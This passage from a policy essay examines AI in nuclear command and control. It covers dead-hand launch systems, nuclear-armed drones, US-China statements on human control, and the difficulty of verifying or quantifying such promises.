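In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August article about the results, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that no country is likely to share the source code of its launch system, and that if automation brings an advantage, countries will be tempted to bluff about having it. They think an uncertain claim could still work, because even a modest chance that the system is real might make an opponent hesitate. Advances in AI also make such a claim more plausible than it used to be. Their guess that an uncertain claim could work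 is reasonable, but it remains untested because their surveys didn't vary how certain people were about the system.

They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and conclude that the danger should be taken seriously. Their advice is close to Scharre's: countries should strengthen their second strikes, avoid automated launch themselves and seek an international ban on it. They also want NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat. Horowitz is therefore still on the same side as in 2019, but he now has some evidence that a reckless government could gain from automation. This makes Scharre's case harder in one respect, because it's harder to talk a country out of a dangerous system if the system is also useful.

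The imagined Russian system in the survey would also respond to conventional missiles or aircraft, unlike Perimeter, which reportedly needed a nuclear explosion to set it off. Warning systems would have to tell those missiles and aircraft apart from everything else in the sky over a war zone, so the risk of a mistake would be far greater.

### Which countries would take the risk

Horowitz and colleagues predicted that countries unsure they could retaliate after a first strike would be the most likely to accept risky automation. A country that expects to lose its arsenal in such a strike may prefer the risk of an accident to the risk of being disarmed, while a country confident it can retaliate gains little from responding faster.

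They saw signs of this in China. Chinese officials worried more that their warning systems would miss a sudden, stealthy attack than that they would raise a false alarm. American officials had the opposite priority. China was investing in AI to help its forces recognise and respond to a disarming strike, and a government that fears missing an attack has a reason to set its software to sound the alarm on weaker evidence.

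According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider found that war game players who feared a total breakdown of command often wanted to hand the launch decision to algorithms. The games were short and stressful, and the players seldom explained how such a system would work. The games show how attractive the idea can be under pressure, but a real government would have to choose and build the system well before a crisis.

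The history of Perimeter complicates the prediction. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads in the 1980s but mainly feared losing the leaders and communications needed to use them, a problem more missiles would not have solved. Scharre's remedy, a stronger second strike, would therefore make dead hands less tempting only if command posts and radio links could survive an attack along with the weapons.

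### Could AI make a first strike work?

Some strategists worry that AI could take away a country's ability to launch a second strike, because software that searches huge amounts of sensor data might find hidden submarines and truck-mounted missiles. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a disarming strike made possible by AI is "super unlikely". The attacker would need to know where almost every weapon was in real time, destroy nearly all of them, and have missile defences that could stop the one or two left.

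A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to destroy every missile in a first strike. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance for each missile, it falls to about 0.6 per cent. In practice the attempts may not be independent, since one breakthrough in tracking could expose every launcher and one good decoy could protect many. Even so, few leaders would risk having their cities hit by the surviving missiles.

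Submarines are even harder to target. Horowitz and colleagues explain that a fleet of cheap underwater drones would have to detect, identify and track every submarine, and guide a weapon to each one, at nearly the same time. Small drones have short-range sensors and limited battery life, and radio works poorly underwater. AI has improved enormously since they wrote this in 2019, but most of these obstacles come from physics and equipment, and better software can only partly offset them.

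Scharre is more worried that a country will feel vulnerable, even if no attacker would dare to strike. That country may then build more weapons or be tempted to launch early in a crisis. He thinks China's nuclear buildup is partly a response to American drones, satellites and other technology. Schwartz and Horowitz put China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads in August 2026, on course for about 1,500 by 2035. Scharre doesn't say how much of this growth he attributes to China's sense of vulnerability, which outsiders can't easily separate from its other motives. A larger arsenal might make China feel safer and so less tempted by risky automation. But American planners now want enough weapons to counter Russia and China together, and if they get them, both countries may build more in response.

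This complicates one use of AI that Scharre accepts, finding mobile missile launchers in images. It can reassure a country that no surprise attack is coming, but it can also convince a rival that the rival's own launchers are no longer safe. Engineers can judge whether to trust a classifier by its accuracy, but that doesn't show a government whether using it will make war less likely.

### Nuclear-armed drones

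A country that fears losing its bombers on the ground could also keep uncrewed bombers in the air. B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of up to about 40 hours, according to Horowitz and colleagues, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 hours by 2019. A refuelled drone could stay in the air near its targets for several days.

Scharre objects to nuclear-armed drones, even though ballistic missiles don't have crews either. He and Depp argue that launching a missile is a decision to carry out a nuclear strike, whereas a country might launch a drone that can return only to warn an enemy or to have it in position for a later order. In the meantime, nuclear weapons are travelling with nobody on board, and control over them depends on a radio link and the drone's own software.

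Operators can lose contact with a drone. In 2011 American operators lost contact with an RQ-170, a secret stealth drone, over Afghanistan, and it ended up in Iranian hands. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost communications. If either drone had carried a nuclear weapon, someone else could have obtained the weapon, or a country that saw the drone coming could have been alarmed. Hackers could also interfere with a nuclear-armed drone. Cutting its radio link would remove one way for them to get in, but the owner could then no longer call the drone back.

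Depp and Scharre conclude that nuclear weapons need direct, physical human control until someone decides to use them. That is a little too strong as a general rule, since missiles in silos have no crews beside them. But unlike a drone on patrol, a silo stays in one place on guarded home territory.

Depp and Scharre want an official policy against putting nuclear weapons on any recoverable uncrewed craft. It would matter soonest for the B-21, a new American bomber that can carry nuclear weapons and is meant to be able to fly without a crew. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted people on board for nuclear missions. Depp and Scharre think most senior officers would agree with him, but they still want the policy made official.

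Russia's Poseidon fits less neatly into this distinction. It is a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone that Putin presented in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, which is consistent with the prediction about countries worried for their second strike. Even at its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take more than two days to reach New York from the Barents Sea. If Russia couldn't recall it, it might still be on its way after the two sides had agreed to end a war. A recall order would have to reach it underwater, and an enemy might find a way to interfere. It is unclear how much AI Poseidon uses. One Russian report suggested that it could evade submarine hunters by itself, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to follow a simple, fairly direct route.

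Horowitz and colleagues classed Poseidon with missiles and torpedoes, as a weapon that isn't meant to return. Depp and Scharre discuss it alongside drone bombers because Russia could in principle send it on patrol. A ban limited to recoverable drones might therefore not cover Poseidon, even though it is the only nuclear-armed drone Depp and Scharre name that a country is developing.

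## Human control of nuclear weapons and the US–China statements

Scharre wants nuclear powers to adopt a broad rule that people should make every decision to use nuclear weapons. His calls to give up dead hands and nuclear-armed drones are part of this. In 2024 Depp and Scharre asked the Pentagon to turn the rule into detailed guidance. They also saw advantages in making it law, and they wanted all five permanent members of the UN Security Council to agree to it.

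The US government had already adopted the principle in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for any "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. Britain's military AI strategy of the same year promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of what AI its forces used. The United States, Britain and France also made a joint promise at the UN in 2022, with wording similar to the American review's.

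The word "informing" makes the American promise unusually broad, because it covers the work that shapes a president's view of an attack as well as the order to respond. Governments have been less willing to repeat it in documents about AI. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the joint UN paper doesn't mention AI. The State Department drafted similar nuclear language for its declaration on military AI, but the final text, which more than 40 countries had endorsed by November 2023, doesn't refer to nuclear weapons.

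A new administration can replace a posture review. Depp and Scharre argue for a law because later leaders who were more willing to take risks could not drop the rule without Congress. They point to a bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which a bipartisan group of representatives introduced in April 2023. It would bar funding for any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Congress set a precedent in the 1980s, when it required an "affirmative human decision" in the strategic missile defences that the United States was then developing.

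The bill is narrower than the 2022 policy because it deals with launching weapons, so it would not restrict a program that warns the president of an attack. Even a system like Perimeter might be allowed, since officers in a bunker reportedly take the final step in a launch. This is a good reason for the separate promise on dead hands that Depp and Scharre want.

### What the human has to do

Governments don't agree on what these promises mean. According to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), a report by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, they share no definition of "human in the loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control", which makes it harder to agree on common rules. Depp and Scharre show that the American phrase is unclear even within the United States.

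Suppose a program finds signs in satellite images that an enemy is fuelling missiles at thirty sites. It estimates that an attack is likely and recommends a response. An officer reads the recommendation to the president, who approves it. The system could not have acted without the officer and the president, but nobody has looked at the images or considered another explanation.

Whether this meets the 2022 policy depends on which actions count as "critical". It may comply if only the actions immediately around the president count, but if the word also covers work further down the chain of command, a person would have to examine the evidence before the warning was sent up. Depp and Scharre raise the same question about the steps after the president's decision.

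They also ask how much of the raw data people must review. No team could carefully examine images of thirty sites in a few minutes, so a workable rule might require analysts to check the few images that the program's conclusion depends on most.

Their last question is whether the person is a backup in case the AI fails or takes part throughout by analysing information, drawing up options and making recommendations. They think it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine for hours, suddenly notice an error and take over. They cite the Air France crash of 2009 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as evidence that designers have to plan for how crews and automation affect each other.

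Involving people throughout uses up the minutes that automation was supposed to save. As a compromise, an officer could record a judgement at a few chosen steps before seeing the program's answer. This would take some time, but it would limit automation bias because the officer couldn't simply copy the program.

Depp and Scharre argue that clear answers would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster, since developers would know what they had to build. They add that the Pentagon can change its guidance as technology improves. This suggests putting only the principle into law and leaving the details to the Pentagon, because Congress would struggle to keep a list of approved uses up to date.

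### Two algorithms and a shared flaw

The protection offered by Depp and Scharre's idea of two independent AI systems would depend on how often both fail together. Suppose, hypothetically, that each system wrongly reports an attack on one day in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day roughly once in 2,700 years. But if a tenth of each system's errors come from a shared flaw, they will be wrong together about once in 10,000 days, or every 27 years.

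Training the two programs on different data removes only some of their shared flaws. Both may receive images from the same satellite, so a fault in the satellite would mislead both. Engineers could run the programs on recorded false alarms and count how often they make the same mistake, but that would test only the kinds of false alarm that have already happened.

### From a rumour to the Lima statement

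In November 2023, before the US and Chinese governments had held any official talks on AI, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, amid rumours of an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. They announced no such agreement, but two months later Depp and Scharre called the rumours a "tantalizing hint" of what nuclear powers could do together.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk and safety. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. That is a little too simple, because the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants. Brookings says the talks focused on military uses of AI, but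 the White House lists no defence ministry from either side.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In June 2026, Scharre and Depp called this "a valuable first step" and noted that they had argued for it. They added that much work remained on both this and the earlier American commitment.

The Lima statement is not binding, and it covers less than the 2022 US policy. It applies to "the decision to use" nuclear weapons but not to the work that informs it. In the example of the thirty missile sites, the president made the decision, so the United States would have complied with the statement even though no one had examined the evidence.

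The Lima statement brought China closer to the Security Council agreement that Depp and Scharre wanted. Four of the five permanent members had now endorsed human control in some form. Russia, which has Perimeter and Poseidon, had not. Even an agreement among all five would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Their arsenals are much smaller than the American and Russian ones, so some of them may have more reason to fear a first strike and therefore to accept risky automation.

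The Geneva talks did not continue after the US changed presidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before a new dialogue began, called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. In the Center for a New American Security's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026), two of Scharre's colleagues there urged Donald Trump to reaffirm it. They wrote that China had raised AI in general terms when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but that no discussions had followed. They wanted experts from both governments to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice.

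### Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that same month to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). A consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

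At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them.

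An incident channel could reduce some of the dangers Depp and Scharre describe, though they did not propose one in 2024. If an American drone lost contact and drifted towards China, the United States could explain what had happened before Chinese officers mistook the drone for an attack. The explanation would have to reach the people watching the screens, which Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch apparently did not.

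Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In his remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and, more narrowly, as saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

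A rule covering every military decision could forbid the automatic mode of existing weapons such as warships' missile defences, while a rule covering only major operations would probably allow it.

China's official account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That could refer equally to weapons or to a civilian system that its developers can no longer control. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions nuclear weapons. By late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

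Judged against what Scharre had asked for, the Shenzhen statement is both broader and weaker than the Lima statement. Bessent's version should cover a nuclear strike, since that is a major military operation, and it also extends to conventional war. But being "involved" is a lower standard than "control", because an officer who only passes on a recommendation is involved.

A promise of human control over all weapons may also be harder to keep than one limited to nuclear weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that senior American officers say they want humans in the loop for weapons generally, but that this isn't official policy. He expects strong competitive pressure to remove people from some conventional combat decisions, because the side that reacts faster may win. A country with a secure second strike faces much less of this pressure over its nuclear weapons.

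### A promise nobody can inspect

None of these statements includes a way for countries to check each other's compliance. Saltini and Pan (2024) write in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there is no simple way to verify a promise of human control. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they can't see software that way. A country could replace its launch software within hours of inspectors approving it. Letting inspectors read the code could also show a rival how to deceive or disable the system. Inspectors might confirm that a bunker has a crew, but they couldn't tell how much the crew relies on an algorithm.

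A promise may still be worth making even if a country would keep the rule anyway. The United States gives up little by promising not to automate nuclear launches, since its own officers don't want to automate them. Depp and Scharre value official statements partly because such statements influence people inside the military as well as foreign governments. An official who wanted to build an automatic launch system would have to persuade the president to break a public commitment.

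This argument is weakest for the countries that cause the most concern. A government that fears a disarming strike may decide it needs automation despite its promises, and it can build the system secretly, as the Soviet Union did. CNAS's analysts note that China has a poor record of complying with agreements with the United States, including one on cybersecurity in 2015. Depp and Scharre point out that the United States has renounced dangerous weapons before, such as anti-satellite weapons that create debris. But other countries could detect a breach of that promise by tracking debris in orbit.

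A pledge works better against a country that wants to use automation as a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz's British surveys suggest that an automated nuclear threat might make some opponents back down. To gain that advantage, a government has to tell its opponent about the system, and so admit that it has broken its promise. The pledge would therefore make such nuclear blackmail less attractive, but it could do little about a secret dead hand.

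### Influence before the final decision

Saltini and Pan, who work on nuclear risks at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argue that a promise of human control can give a false sense of security even if every country keeps it, because an AI system may already have misled the person who decides. They also propose a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch, for example one in ten million per year.

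They take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features. By 1986 they had also set a target that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. To estimate such a risk, engineers draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each way the safeguards might catch or miss it.

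Here is a made-up event tree for nuclear warning. An AI program invents a threat once in ten years. Other systems fail to catch one such error in a hundred, officers miss one in a hundred of those that remain, and leaders order a strike on one in a hundred of the false warnings that reach them. The yearly risk is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

This is one in ten million, the limit Saltini and Pan propose. If the officers come to trust the program and miss one error in five, the risk rises twentyfold, even though the same people are in the loop.

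The example shows that counting humans is a poor way to measure safety, but also that the proposal is hard to carry out. Nobody knows the real numbers, and multiplying them is valid only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. In a crisis, fear and lack of time could weaken several at once. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods struggle with human and organisational failures, and that countries may be unable to estimate the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

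A numerical limit wouldn't solve the verification problem either. To check another country's calculation, a government would need to know how that country's warning system works and how often it fails, which the country wants to hide. The limit would be more useful as a standard that each country applies to itself.

It also differs in principle from Scharre's rule, because a limit on accidents alone would permit a fully automatic launch system if engineers could show that it was safe enough. Scharre would forbid such a system. In practice the two approaches are compatible, since Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to build on the Lima statement, and Scharre wants AI in nuclear operations to meet high standards of reliability.

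Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, welcomed the Lima statement. He wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any country intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he thought AI would almost certainly enter the conventional sensors, intelligence networks and planning tools that feed them. An error there could spread from one system to the next, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading.

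In a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the director of the Arms Control Association quoted the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret large amounts of data. A rule covering only the final decision would therefore miss uses of AI that the command already considers essential, though the statement doesn't show that AI recommends nuclear strikes.

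Scharre agrees with most of this criticism. At the CSIS debate he said that bringing AI into nuclear decision-making would mean "ceding judgment to AI" even with a human in the loop, and he cited the Patriot shootdowns as an example. His questions about the 2022 policy are largely about the earlier steps that worry Shanahan. The main difference is that Scharre wants the Pentagon to define what people must do at each step, while Shanahan puts more weight on also tracing AI's influence through conventional military systems.

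Shanahan would also require officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear planning. This is sensible and would take little effort, but a simple label will become less informative as AI use spreads. If every intelligence report carries one, a president with ten minutes to decide learns very little from it. It would be more useful for officials to disclose which conclusions depend on an AI system's output and whether anyone has confirmed them without it.
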